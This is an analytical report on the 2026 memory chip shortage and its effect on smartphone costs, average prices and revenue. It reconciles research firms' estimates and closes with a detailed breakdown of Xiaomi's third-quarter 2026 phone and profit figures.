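The 30% figure for DRAM and the 54% figure for all memory are compatible. In Counterpoint's mid-range and flagship estimates, DRAM makes up about 56% of the cost of memory and NAND the rest. If the split is similar in a cheap phone where memory is 54% of the cost, DRAM is about 30%.

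The 43% and 54% figures differ because they cover consecutive quarters in the same set of estimates. The 54% figure reappeared in November, when Counterpoint compared it with 20% in the third quarter of 2025. Both Moon and 황 (2026), in *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑*, reported it as the current share. But according to the caption of the Korea Herald's chart, it comes from the March estimates, which run only to the second quarter. Phone memory prices rose by roughly another 11% in the third quarter, enough to lift a share of 54% to about 57%.

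Counterpoint's 54% was also a forecast, and the firm's later data imply slightly different shares. Starting from 43%, an 80% rise in memory prices in the second quarter gives a share of 58%. If memory was instead 20% of the bill a year earlier and the whole bill grew 70%, almost all because of memory, the share is 53%. Counterpoint's own numbers are therefore consistent with any share from 53% to 58%.

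Omdia's figures are harder to reconcile with Counterpoint's. Both firms describe the first quarter of 2026 and count all memory, but Omdia puts memory at nearly 60% of the cost of making phones priced under $400, while Counterpoint puts it at 43% for phones under $200. The different price ranges cannot explain the gap, because Omdia's group includes more expensive phones, in which memory should be a smaller share of the cost.

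Most of the gap between Omdia's and Counterpoint's estimates existed before prices jumped. Omdia found that memory's share of the cost of phones under $400 nearly doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which implies that it started at a little over 30%. Counterpoint's low-end phone started at 20%. If the cost of memory triples, a share of 20% becomes 43% and a share of 31% becomes 57%, so the two firms' figures imply roughly similar increases in the cost of memory. Their starting shares may differ because they assume different amounts of memory or count different parts.

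IDC's estimate is closer to Omdia's. Popal and colleagues reported the share of over 65% alongside a rise in memory costs of nearly 300% in a year, to almost four times the earlier level. These figures imply that memory was about 32% of the bill a year earlier.

Counterpoint's increase in memory's share from 20% to 54% requires memory costs to rise to about 4.7 times their earlier level if other costs stay the same. IDC's July figure of nearly 300% means almost four times, IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) put the rise at over 300% in August, and Popal's October figure means 4.5 times. The July figure is closest in date to Counterpoint's and would give a share of about 50%. Cheaper parts could explain the difference. If phone makers cut the cost of everything except memory by 10%, a rise in memory costs to 4.2 times their earlier level is enough to reach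 54%.

That comparison also shows that these estimates are limited as evidence about prices. Once memory is about half of the bill, even a large difference in its price changes its share by only a few percentage points. The total bill is more sensitive to memory prices. A 10% increase added 2% to the bill when memory was 20% of a phone's cost, and it adds 5.4% when memory is 54%.

Each new increase in memory prices therefore hurts phone makers more than it did in 2025. IDC forecast that memory prices would rise 20% to 30% in the last quarter of 2026, which would add 11% to 16% to the component cost of a phone with a 54% memory share. According to 황, however, Counterpoint forecast in November that phone DRAM prices would stay flat until the end of the year and rise sharply in early 2027.

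### Why a $150 phone suffers more than a $1,000 phone

If memory makes up a share s of the cost of building a phone and its price rises to k times the original, the total cost rises by a fraction s(k − 1). If memory prices quadruple, a phone in which memory was 20% of the cost becomes 60% more expensive to build, and one in which it was 10% becomes 30% more expensive.

Suppose a $150 phone contains $100 of parts, including $20 of memory, and a $1,000 phone contains $450 of parts, including $45 of memory. Both makers then pay four times as much for memory.

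| | $150 phone | $1,000 phone |
|---|---|---|
| Memory cost, before and after | $20 → $80 | $45 → $180 |
| All parts, before and after | $100 → $160 | $450 → $585 |
| Extra cost as a share of the old price | 40% | 13.5% |
| Left after paying for parts, at the old price | −$10 | $415 |

The cost of parts rises by more than twice as many dollars for the expensive phone, but its price still leaves enough to pay for assembly, marketing, tax and the shop's margin. The maker of the cheap phone loses money even before assembly. IDC (2026) wrote in February that "the math simply does not work for a $150 smartphone" when memory costs grow this fast. In July, Jeronimo said Apple and Samsung were strong partly because memory makes up a smaller share of what their parts cost.

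Omdia lists several ways makers of expensive phones can save money on other parts. Some Chinese brands have gone back to a simpler type of OLED screen in certain high-end models, which saves $3 to $5 a phone. Makers can also fit fewer cameras or smaller image sensors. Using an older processor saves the most, at 30% to 40% of the chip's cost. On a $100 processor that would be $30 to $40, which covers a good part of the $100 to $150 increase Counterpoint projected for flagships in March, but much less of the increase it reported in July.

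Phones over $600 offer the most room for this because, according to Omdia, the processor is still their most expensive part. Counterpoint found that DRAM had overtaken the processor in cost in premium phones. The two findings could both be right, since Omdia was describing the first quarter and Counterpoint the second, and Counterpoint's example is a phone with 16 GB of DRAM.

Even though Omdia says screens, sensors and radio parts remain plentiful, makers of cheap phones have few such savings left because they had already chosen inexpensive ones. In the illustration above, the $150 phone has $80 of non-memory parts. Its maker would have to cut the cost of those parts by three quarters to absorb the $60 increase.

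Phone makers can also save only so much by using less memory. Tom's Hardware's *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* describes a "cost floor", a minimum cost for producing, testing and packaging even a low-capacity chip. Halving a phone's memory therefore cuts its memory cost by less than half. Phone makers are paying more mostly because supply is scarce. Memory makers' profit margins rose along with their prices, so the article goes too far in attributing the higher floor to production costs that have "skyrocketed".

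In the estimates above, memory's share rises mainly because the total cost grows. If buyers accept a higher price, the maker can spend as many dollars as before on the other parts. Makers who keep the old price have to remove something. Tom's Hardware also concludes that no money is left for the processor, screen or battery when memory takes about two thirds of the budget, which would be true if the total budget were fixed.

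Makers of cheap phones can reduce their dependence on scarce LPDDR4X memory by moving to the newer LPDDR5, but this raises costs further, according to Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone OEMs Migrating to Older Budget SoCs*. Cheap phones mostly pair LPDDR4 with eMMC or older UFS storage, and LPDDR5 usually comes with UFS 3.x or newer. A maker that changes the memory may therefore have to pay for better storage too.

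Some makers have turned to used chips instead. TrendForce estimated in November that 3% to 4% of the smartphones shipped in 2026 contain recycled memory and that the share could reach 7% to 9% in 2027, according to Moon. Most of these chips are 4 GB LPDDR4X parts used in basic 4G phones that sell for less than 1,299 yuan ($190) in China. Workers heat an old circuit board until the chip comes off and then attach new solder balls, a process called reballing. An engineer at a South Korean chip-testing company told the Korea Herald that a recovered chip can perform as well as a new one, but that the heat can cause microscopic cracks and suppliers may know little about the chip's past use. Used chips therefore save makers money but may fail later, and buyers may not know about the risk.

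### Costs other than memory

Memory accounts for almost all of the increase in the cost of low-end phones, according to Counterpoint's July estimates. Other costs matter more for mid-range and expensive models. Baburajan lists processors and multilayer ceramic capacitors, tiny parts that steady the voltage on a circuit board, among the components that were becoming more expensive by late 2026. In July, Wang's *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* (2026) also reported higher costs for "other key upstream components" and said that these and memory were forcing brands to reduce their cheap and mid-priced models.

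Flagship processors are getting more expensive because chip designers are moving to a 2-nanometer manufacturing process, the newest generation. Shenghao Bai, a senior analyst at Counterpoint, expected these chips to raise the cost of future flagship phones further. Bai thought makers would earn slightly lower gross margins on these phones than on the equivalent 2025 models, even after raising retail prices. Processor costs would have risen without a memory shortage, since new processors usually cost more than the ones they replace, but makers now have to pay more for memory at the same time.

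The other parts of a mid-range phone also appear to have risen in cost, by roughly 7% to 14%. The total bill rose 52% in a year, according to Counterpoint, and memory made up 40% of the new total. If the old bill was $100, the new one is $152, with $61 for memory and $91 for everything else. IDC put memory at 15% to 20% of the bill before the worst of the increase, which would mean the other parts used to cost $80 to $85. Their cost rose even though Counterpoint says that fewer mid-range phones now come with superior processors and cameras.

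This estimate depends on combining two firms' definitions of a mid-range phone. If memory was only 9% of the old bill, the other parts did not become more expensive, but memory costs would have had to rise almost sevenfold in a year, well above both IDC's and Counterpoint's figures. It is more likely that the other parts also became more expensive, by $6 to $11 on a $100 bill, which is still much less than the $41 to $46 that memory added.

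The war between the United States and Iran raised costs outside the bill of materials. IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) attributes a "fresh layer of cost pressure" to higher oil prices and transport costs, but gives no dollar amount and calls the memory shortage the dominant force. Phones are valuable for their weight, so freight is normally a minor part of their price. But a cheap phone costs about as much to ship as an expensive one, so any increase takes a larger share of the cheap phone's margin.

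The bill of materials also excludes tariffs on finished phones, which vary with where a company makes and sells them. IDC's May analysis does not list tariffs among the causes of the 2026 decline. A tariff set as a percentage of a phone's import value increases the effect of memory prices. If a maker raises the import price by $60 to cover memory, a 10% tariff adds another $6.

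## How higher costs became a record average price

By November 2026, phone makers had responded to higher parts costs by raising prices, cutting memory and withdrawing low-margin models, according to Counterpoint (IANS, *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026*, 2026).

Raising prices and dropping cheap models both increase the average selling price, while cutting the memory at the same price leaves it unchanged.

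### Price increases

In early April 2026, Lu Weibing, president of Xiaomi's smartphone division, wrote on the Chinese social network Weibo that 12 GB of RAM and 512 GB of storage cost the company 1,500 yuan ($220) more than in the first quarter of 2025. *Xiaomi reveals how much smartphone costs have actually risen* (Brecher, 2026) mentions the Redmi Note 15 Pro+ as a phone that would need a much higher price. It sold for $479 on Amazon, so the $220 increase equals 46% of its price.

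Lu's figure is high compared with other estimates from the time. Gizchina's *Rising Memory Costs Threaten Future of Flagship "Ultra" Smartphones* (2026) put 16 GB of RAM and 1 terabyte of storage at just over $280 in the first quarter. If DRAM and storage accounted for that cost in the proportions Counterpoint gave for flagships, the memory and storage in Xiaomi's smaller configuration would have cost about $170 in total, less than the increase Lu described. Lu was probably referring to second-quarter prices, which were another 50% to 80% higher.

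On April 11, Xiaomi raised the Chinese list prices of the Redmi K90 Pro Max, Redmi Turbo 5 and Redmi Turbo 5 Max. It had not announced similar increases outside China, where most of its phones already cost more. Lu promised to lower prices again as soon as memory became cheaper. IDC does not expect that to happen soon. It forecasts that the average phone price will peak in the second quarter of 2028, and that the average for that year will be $685.

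In late January, Samsung executive Wonjin Lee said the company would have to consider "repricing our products", DW reported. The Galaxy S26 series went on sale in March at higher prices than the previous generation, according to Telecompaper's *Samsung raises Galaxy S26 prices as memory costs rise*. Samsung raised the prices again on October 1. Rao (2026) lists the US prices, rounded here to the nearest dollar, in *The Galaxy S26 price increase we were dreading is here*.

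| Phone | Price at launch | Price from October 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S26, 256 GB | $900 | $1,000 | 11% |
| Galaxy S26 Plus, 256 GB | $1,100 | $1,200 | 9% |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra, 256 GB | $1,300 | $1,400 | 8% |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra, 1 TB | $1,800 | $2,000 | 11% |

The price of the 1-terabyte version rose by twice as many dollars as the prices of the others. It is also the only version with 16 GB of RAM instead of 12 GB, so memory makes up more of its cost.

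Apple raised its prices later. In early 2026 it kept the iPhone 17e at $599 and doubled the base storage to 256 GB. By June its chief executive, Tim Cook, was calling price increases "unavoidable", according to Gizchina's *iPhone 18 Pro and Foldable Tipped for Price Hikes* (2026). By October 1, Apple had raised the prices of iPhones already on sale, which Rao calls a rare step, and was charging more for the new iPhone 18 Pro series.

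Buyers of expensive phones can absorb such increases more easily. IDC said in August that long-term, interest-free financing is more common in developed markets such as the US and the UK. A $100 increase spread over 24 months adds about $4 a month.

In March, Counterpoint Research expected retail prices to rise by about $30 for low-end phones and by $150 to $200 for some flagships. The Galaxy S26 Ultra's price increase in South Korea fits the flagship estimate. Samsung added about 100,000 won at launch, according to Gizchina, and another 149,600 won to the 256 GB version in October, for a total of about $180. Xiaomi's 17 Ultra cost about $145 more in South Korea, just below the estimated range.

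The low-end estimate is harder to test against individual models, but a $30 increase would not have covered makers' added costs. Counterpoint later found that the bill of materials for a low-end phone had risen 70% in a year. For a phone whose parts used to cost $100, a $30 price increase covers less than half of the extra $70. The maker has to absorb the rest by cutting the specification or its own profit, or stop making the phone.

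### Less memory in each phone

IDC predicted in February that phones with 12 GB of RAM would go back to 8 GB. In October, reports suggested that this would become common in 2027. Fixed Focus Digital, a phone leaker on Weibo, wrote that several Android makers were planning mid-range phones with 8 GB in the basic version and 12 GB in the top one. Budget phones would start at 4 GB, which Gangwar (2026), in *Big downgrade*, considers unlikely to run Android acceptably. The top version of those phones might have 6 GB, according to 快科技's *12GB内存不再是标配！曝多家厂商调整新机配置 中端机回归8GB* (2026).

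Samsung may also offer flagships with less memory. According to Shaik (2026), in *Samsung may change Galaxy S27 memory options as chip prices soar*, it plans 8 GB versions of the Galaxy S27 and S27+ to keep their starting prices low, whereas the Galaxy S26 starts at 12 GB. Neither Samsung nor the Android makers in the leak have confirmed these plans, so they are weaker evidence than the price increases. Gizchina reported in April that some makers had already returned to 4 GB of memory in their basic versions and that others had made 256 GB of storage the default instead of 512 GB, but it named no models.

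Using 8 GB of DRAM instead of 12 GB saved a maker roughly $27 a phone in the first quarter. This estimate uses Gizchina's first-quarter cost for DRAM and storage, with the same split between them as before, which puts DRAM at nearly $7 a gigabyte. The price rises of the next two quarters would have increased the saving to between $45 and $55, about half of what Samsung added to the price of most Galaxy S26 versions in October.

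Makers are also dropping the lowest-memory versions of their phones, which raises both the minimum specification and the lowest price. Counterpoint described this in November, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026). Makers can do this while cutting memory in other models, so average memory per phone is a poor measure of those cuts. If enough 4 GB phones disappear, the average rises even while mid-range phones go from 12 GB to 8 GB.

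### Dropping the model

CMF, a budget brand started by the London phone maker Nothing, cancelled its Phone 3 Pro in mid-2026. In *AI is officially starting to kill budget phones*, Johnston (2026) describes it as one of the first phones cancelled because of the memory shortage. Makers rarely announce such cancellations, because they can let an old model sell out and not replace it.

Makers shipped 173 million phones priced under $100 in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments of these phones were almost 60% lower than a year earlier, and IDC reported that Android makers were cutting low-end models in favor of more expensive ones. Part of the drop may reflect price increases that moved models above $100 rather than cancellations.

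IDC wrote in February that most makers focused on cheap phones planned to cut specifications or move their sales above $200. It doubted that emerging markets had enough buyers at that price. Counterpoint's November analysis found that prices of the remaining phones under $200 were moving toward the top of that range. Counterpoint expected some buyers to move up to a more expensive phone, but more to keep their old phone longer or buy a refurbished one, which would leave them out of the average price of new phones.

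### How much comes from price and how much from product mix

GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains the effect of product mix with a shop that sells equal numbers of $150 and $450 phones, for an average price of $300. If the cheaper phone runs out, the average rises 50% to $450, although neither phone's price has changed.

In its latest forecast, from December, IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise from about $455 in 2025 to $586 in 2026 and $682 in 2027. According to 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), passed-on costs and the smaller share of cheap phones both contribute to the increase, but the article does not break down how much each adds.

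The following illustration estimates the division for 2025 to 2027. It separates phones below $200 from those above and assumes the cheaper ones averaged $130 in 2025. Since the whole market averaged $455, the others must have averaged $691. The middle column keeps both averages at their 2025 levels and changes only the number of phones in each group.

| | 2025 | 2027 with 2025 prices | 2027, IDC forecast |
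|---|---|---|---|
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 180 million | 180 million |
| Phones at $200 or more | 734 million | 773 million | 773 million |
| Average price under $200 | $130 (assumed) | $130 | – |
| Average price at $200 or more | $691 (calculated) | $691 | – |
| Average price of all phones | $455 | $585 | $682 |

The middle average is

(180 × $130 + 773 × $691) ÷ 953 = $585

The change in mix alone therefore raises the average by $130, from $455 to $585, which is 57% of the total $227 increase. The remaining $97 corresponds to a price increase of about 17% in both groups.

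The $130 assumption is reasonable. IDC counted about 173 million phones that cost less than $100 in 2025, 190 million between $100 and $150, and 170 million between $150 and $200. If the first group averaged $80 and the other two averaged the middle of their range, the overall average would be about $127. The result also does not depend much on the assumption. With an average of $100, the mix accounts for 63% of the increase, and with $160 it accounts for 52%.

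A bigger problem is the boundary at $200. If a maker raises the price of a phone from $180 to $220, the buyer pays $40 more for the same phone. But the calculation replaces a $130 phone in the cheap group with a $691 phone in the expensive group, so it counts the $40 price increase as a $561 change in mix.

The forecast offers some evidence that this happens often. The number of phones sold at $200 or more rises by 39 million between 2025 and 2027, while the total market shrinks by 314 million. Some of these phones will go to people who used to buy cheaper ones, which is a real change in mix. But a $30 increase, the amount Counterpoint expected for low-end phones, would also move any phone that cost between $170 and $200 into the higher group.

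If 39 million of the phones in the higher group in 2027 are models that cost $180 in 2025, product mix accounts for 48% of the increase in the average instead of 57%. If 100 million are, the share falls to 34%. A count of 100 million is high but possible, since about 170 million phones cost between $150 and $200 in 2025. Product mix probably explains between a third and a half of the increase.

These corrections raise the estimated two-year price increase for a comparable phone from 17% to between 21% and 28%. Baburajan reports that IDC expects major brands to raise prices by 10% to 30% across their product ranges, which is in line with this estimate.

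IDC's forecasts give little sign that the mix is also changing among phones above $200, for example toward iPhones. They imply about 250 million iPhones in 2025 and 247 million in 2027, and a drop in the iPhone's share of this group from 34% to 32%. Its share of the whole market still rises because fewer cheap Android phones are sold.

Results for the third quarter of 2026 also show both effects. Counterpoint found that the worldwide average price rose 27% from a year earlier, while Apple's average rose 19% and Samsung's 21%, according to 황 (2026), in *애플, 3분기 글로벌 스마트폰 매출 점유율 50%⋯역대 최고*. Apple's larger share of shipments probably explains part of the difference, since its phones cost far more than the average. A single brand's average also depends on both prices and the mix of models sold. Counterpoint attributed Samsung's increase to higher prices for the cheaper Galaxy A phones and stronger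 sales of expensive models such as the Galaxy Z Fold8.

### How revenue grows while shipments fall

In the third quarter of 2026, shipments fell 19% but the average price rose 27%, so market revenue rose about 3% (0.81 × 1.27 = 1.03), to $114 billion (Lee, 2026, *Global smartphone revenue rises despite sharp shipment decline*).

The average price has to rise by a larger percentage than shipments fall. If shipments fall by a fraction d, revenue stays the same when the average price rises by

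d ÷ (1 − d)

For a 19% fall in shipments, that is 23.5%.

| | Change in shipments | Price rise needed to keep revenue level | Change in average price | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2026 (Counterpoint) | −19% | 23.5% | +27% | +3% |
| 2026 (IDC, December forecast) | −14% | 16.3% | +28.7% | about +11% (calculated) |
| 2027 (IDC, December forecast) | −12.6% | 14.4% | +16.5% | +1.9% |

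In February, IDC expected revenue to fall by 0.5% in 2026 and warned that higher prices would make it look "deceptively stable." Its newer figures imply revenue of about $639 billion in 2026 and $650 billion in 2027.

The disappearance of cheap phones alone cannot produce this growth. If GeekRadar's shop sells 100 phones of each kind, it takes in $60,000. If the $150 phone runs out and the shop still sells 100 of the $450 phone, it takes in $45,000. The average price rises 50%, but revenue falls 25%.

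If the whole market lost 353 million phones at $130 each, revenue would fall by $46 billion, from $576 billion to about $531 billion. IDC forecasts 2027 revenue $119 billion above that lower figure. The additional 39 million phones priced above $200 would bring in at most $27 billion at the old average price. Most of the other $92 billion has to come from higher prices, and some from buyers choosing more expensive phones within the same price group. Product mix therefore explains a good part of the record average price but little of the growth in revenue.

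That growth went to few companies. In the third quarter, Apple took half of the market's revenue, its highest share ever, and its revenue rose 17% from a year earlier. Samsung took 19%, and its revenue rose 14%. These figures imply that Apple's revenue grew by about $8 billion and Samsung's by nearly $3 billion, while the whole market grew by only about $3 billion. The other makers' combined revenue fell about 18%, although Xiaomi's stayed roughly level.

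Much of the higher revenue goes to memory makers, so it does not necessarily raise phone makers' profits. Lee reports that memory costs are squeezing phone makers' margins. Tarun Pathak, a director at Counterpoint, considers Apple an exception because it can pass the higher cost on to buyers while losing few of them.

Counterpoint expects market revenue to start falling in the fourth quarter, as the drop in shipments outweighs the rise in prices. IDC's forecasts make that look unlikely. IDC expects an average price of $736 for the quarter, 42.1% higher than a year earlier, so revenue would fall only if shipments dropped by more than about 30%. It expects shipments to drop 14% for the whole year.

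### Whether the record survives inflation

Other research firms also find record or sharply higher prices. Counterpoint measured an average of $442 in the third quarter, its highest for any quarter, according to 每经网's *机构：全球智能手机平均售价创单季度历史最高水平* (2026). The same outlet reported Omdia's forecast that the average would rise 21%, from $467 in 2025 to $565 in 2026. The firms report different average prices but agree that the average is rising by more than a fifth.

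Ordinary inflation accounts for only a small part of such a large one-year increase. In Germany, the average price of a new smartphone rose from €591 in 2024 to €605 in 2025, according to the industry association Bitkom. That 2.4% rise, in the last year before the shortage reached phone prices, was close to the general rate of inflation.

The comparison with 2012 is closer. After inflation, the $523 forecast was below IDC's 2012 average, but the $586 forecast in December is about 5% above it. US consumer prices were about 40% higher in 2025 than in 2012. If they rise another 3% to 4% in 2026, the 2012 average of $387 is worth about $560 in 2026 dollars. They would have to rise about 8% in 2026 to erase the difference.

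After adjusting for inflation, the record may still not hold against the years before 2012. The $586 average is worth a little over $400 in 2012 dollars, which is only slightly above the 2012 average. Smartphones probably cost more in 2010 and 2011, when there were fewer cheap Android models, so the average in those years may have been higher still. IDC's forecast of $682 for 2027 would exceed the 2012 average by a wider margin.

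Exchange rates also affect an average in dollars. A dollar bought about 7.2 yuan in 2025 and about 6.7 at the rate IT之家 used in November 2026, so a phone whose price in yuan stayed the same became about 8% more expensive in dollars. China buys a little under a quarter of the world's smartphones, so the stronger yuan might account for one or two percentage points of the 28.7% increase in the worldwide average, even though Chinese buyers did not pay more because of it.

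## Xiaomi, Oppo and the Chinese brands that cut back or withdrew

In the third quarter of 2025, Xiaomi received an average of 1,063 yuan (about $148) for each phone it shipped, according to its *Results Announcement for the Three and Nine Months Ended September 30, 2025*. IDC's worldwide average for that year was about three times as high. Xiaomi's gross margin on phones was 11.1%, or about 118 yuan a phone, which had to help pay for research, advertising and administration.

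If memory made up 20% of Xiaomi's production cost, Counterpoint's figure for a low-end phone at the time, it cost about 189 yuan a phone. A 62% rise in memory prices would then have used up the 118 yuan margin. DRAM contract prices rose 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025 and by at least as much again in the first quarter of 2026.

Xiaomi's phone margin was already shrinking before memory became scarce. It had been 11.7% in the third quarter of 2024, and Caixin Global (2025) linked the decline to stronger competition in China.

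Xiaomi also sells many of its phones in countries where buyers have little money to spare. In the third quarter of 2025, it ranked second in Latin America and the Middle East and third in Africa and Southeast Asia. Oppo and Vivo compete in many of these countries too. Transsion, the company behind Tecno, Infinix and Itel, depends even more on cheap phones, which it sells mainly in Africa and South Asia.

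Early in 2026, the Chinese news site Jiemian reported that Oppo had cut its shipment target for the year by up to 20%, and that Xiaomi, Vivo and Transsion had lowered theirs too. These internal targets may have assumed growth, so a 20% cut does not necessarily mean shipping 20% fewer phones than in 2025. Xiaomi shipped 61.9 million phones in the second and third quarters of 2026 combined, 28% fewer than a year earlier.

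### Xiaomi's phone business in the third quarter of 2026

In third-quarter results published on November 24, Xiaomi reported shipping 30.7 million phones, 29% fewer than a year earlier. The average price rose 40% to 1,486 yuan, a company record, so phone revenue fell only 0.8%, to 45.6 billion yuan. The gross margin on phones fell to 9.2%, according to 凤凰网财经's *港股突然大跌，这家科技巨头利润暴跌近57%* (2026).

The table adds figures from Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The last two rows are calculated from revenue, margin and shipments.

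| | July–Sept 2024 | July–Sept 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 43.1 million | 43.3 million | 31.2 million | 30.7 million |
| Average price | 1,102 yuan | 1,063 yuan | 1,351 yuan | 1,486 yuan |
| Phone revenue | 47.5 billion yuan | 46.0 billion yuan | 42.1 billion yuan | 45.6 billion yuan |
| Gross margin on phones | 11.7% | 11.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Gross profit per phone | 129 yuan | 118 yuan | 115 yuan | 137 yuan |
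| Total gross profit on phones | 5.6 billion yuan | 5.1 billion yuan | 3.6 billion yuan | 4.2 billion yuan |

Xiaomi's average gross profit per phone rose from 118 yuan to 137 yuan in a year. The average price rose by 423 yuan, from 1,063 to 1,486, while the average production cost rose by about 404 yuan. Xiaomi's margin still fell because its profit per phone grew by a smaller percentage than the price.

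The memory shortage accounts for only part of the 404 yuan, about $60, because Xiaomi also shipped a larger proportion of expensive phones, which have costlier screens, cameras and processors. This change in product mix also explains part of the price increase.

Xiaomi's total gross profit on phones fell by about 0.9 billion yuan because it sold fewer of them. At the earlier gross profit of 118 yuan per phone, shipping 12.6 million fewer phones cost it about 1.5 billion yuan. Higher profit on each phone it still sold offset about 0.6 billion of that. Gross profit per phone rose 16%, but it would have had to rise 41% to make up for the lost volume.

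With the same costs and shipments, Xiaomi would have matched the previous year's total gross profit if its average phone price had been another 30 yuan, or 2%, higher. It may have judged that charging more would lose it too many buyers.

The margin was higher than the second quarter's 8.5% but 1.9 percentage points lower than in the third quarter of 2025. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi’s Third-Quarter Profit Plunges 68% as Memory Chip Costs Keep Rising* (2026) lists the quarterly improvement alongside changes from a year earlier, so it is easy to mistake for a year-on-year gain.

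### How much of the decline was Xiaomi's choice

Xiaomi said its shipments fell in the third quarter mainly because it chose to ship fewer cheap phones worldwide. For the second quarter, it cited both its reduction in cheap and mid-range phones and "weakened global demand" caused by rising component prices.

Xiaomi quoted Omdia's estimate that the whole market shrank 20% in the third quarter. If Xiaomi's shipments had fallen at the same rate, it would have shipped 34.6 million phones, about 4 million more than it did. Roughly 9 million of the 12.6 million drop in its shipments therefore matches the market's decline, and the other 4 million reflects lost market share. Xiaomi's share was 12.1%, down from 13.6% a year earlier, although it rose in each of the first three quarters of 2026.

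That division does not show how much of the decline was Xiaomi's choice and how much was weak demand, because the market total also reflects other makers' decisions to withdraw cheap phones. But the loss of share does show that Xiaomi retreated further than its average competitor.

Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Xiaomi's market share fell from 20.9% to 16.5% in Europe, from 16.9% to 13.5% in the Middle East, from 17.9% to 16.2% in Latin America and from 12.6% to 10.9% in Africa, but rose from 16.7% to 19.3% in Southeast Asia. Seasonal launches can move these shares by a point or two, but the falls in Europe and the Middle East look too large for launches alone to explain.

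Xiaomi's shipments also fell faster abroad than in China. *最难季度之后，小米要换打法了* (2026), an article in the magazine China Entrepreneur, reports that its Chinese shipments fell 20.4%. Xiaomi had about 17% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to its filing for that year. At that share, it would have shipped roughly 11 million phones in China in the third quarter and 32 million elsewhere. For worldwide shipments to fall 29%, those outside China would have had to fall about 32%.

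This shift raises Xiaomi's average price even if no model becomes more expensive, because its phones sell for more in China. In the second quarter, phones retailing for at least 3,000 yuan made up 32.1% of its sales there, a record and 4.5 percentage points more than a year earlier. Xiaomi's business abroad still depends on cheap and mid-range models, according to China Entrepreneur.

### Why Xiaomi's net profit fell by 8.4 billion yuan

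Xiaomi's net profit fell 68%, from 12.3 billion yuan to 3.9 billion. Yicai Global attributes this mainly to the cost of memory and other components and to stronger competition. But in Xiaomi's accounts, gross profit from phones fell by only 0.9 billion yuan, about a ninth of the decline in net profit.

The breakdown below is calculated from Xiaomi's 2025 filing and the 2026 results in 凤凰网财经's article. The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

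| Billion yuan | July–Sept 2025 | July–Sept 2026 | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit on phones | 5.1 | 4.2 | −0.9 |
| Gross profit on cars, AI and other new businesses | 7.4 | 4.6 | −2.8 |
| Gross profit on everything else | 13.4 | 12.8 | −0.6 |
| Gains in the value of investments | 5.5 | 3.7 | −1.8 |
| Other income, mainly government subsidies | 1.7 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Operating expenses and remaining items | −18.0 | −19.3 | −1.3 |
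| Net finance costs | −0.2 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Income tax | −2.7 | −0.7 | +2.0 |
| Net profit | 12.3 | 3.9 | −8.4 |

Smaller investment gains, lower subsidies and higher finance costs together reduced Xiaomi's profit before tax by 4.7 billion yuan, five times as much as phones did. These factors have little to do with making phones. Finance costs rose mostly because of a change in the value of what Xiaomi owes to outside investors in its funds.

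Cars and AI were the largest problem among Xiaomi's own products. The division that includes them went from an operating profit of about 0.7 billion yuan to a loss of 3.4 billion. Xiaomi delivered 7% fewer cars, and far fewer of them were the SU7 Ultra, its most expensive model. The division's operating expenses also grew 18.6%, to 8 billion yuan.

Lu Weibing, Xiaomi's president, told China Entrepreneur that the loss widened mainly because of a large increase in AI spending. This fits the change since the second quarter, when the division lost 2.6 billion yuan, because most of the additional 0.8 billion comes from higher operating expenses. Compared with a year earlier, however, gross profit fell by more than twice as much as expenses rose. Both AI costs and weaker car sales contributed to that fall.

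The 0.9 billion yuan is a low estimate of the damage from memory costs, because Xiaomi's tablets, televisions and cars also contain memory. The company named component prices among the reasons for its lower margin on cars. But even if memory had caused Xiaomi's entire fall in gross profit, it would explain only 4.3 billion of the 10.4 billion yuan that the company lost before tax.

Xiaomi's adjusted net profit, which leaves out items such as the revaluation of investments, fell by 6.4 billion yuan, or 57%. Phones account for about 14% of that decline, and the swing in the car and AI division accounts for nearly two thirds.

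Net profit is a particularly poor measure of the phone business over short periods. It fell from 9.5 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 to 3.9 billion in the third, while gross profit on phones rose by about 0.6 billion. Investment gains of 6.5 billion yuan had lifted second-quarter net profit.

Xiaomi can also afford thin margins on phones for longer than a company that sells nothing else. Its internet business, mainly advertising and games on its devices, made about 7 billion yuan of gross profit in the third quarter, compared with 4.2 billion from phones. Xiaomi had about 772 million monthly users in September, most of whom had bought their devices earlier, so this income does not fall immediately when shipments do. If shipments stay low for several years, fewer people will replace their old phone with another Xiaomi, and internet income will fall too.

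Without that income, the phone business would look much weaker. In the second quarter, operating expenses were 14.2% of revenue in the division that combines phones, household devices and internet services. If phones bore an average share of those expenses, their 8.5% gross margin did not cover them. Xiaomi does not publish a separate operating profit for phones, but the shortfall could be larger because advertising probably costs less to run than a phone range.

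Xiaomi was still far from having to leave the market. Between January 1 and November 19, it spent about HK$13.1 billion buying back its own shares. Its third-quarter revenue and adjusted profit slightly beat analysts' expectations, and its share price rose more than 6% the next morning, although it had fallen by about a third since the start of the year.

### Lu Weibing on prices and stockpiled memory

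Lu had warned a year earlier that the pressure in 2026 would be "much heavier" than in 2025. According to The Standard's *Xiaomi warns of higher smartphone prices due to surging memory chip costs*, Xiaomi expected phone prices to rise further but not enough to offset the cost of memory. Its margin did fall, but by the third quarter revenue per phone had risen by enough yuan to cover the higher cost, helped by the move to more expensive models.

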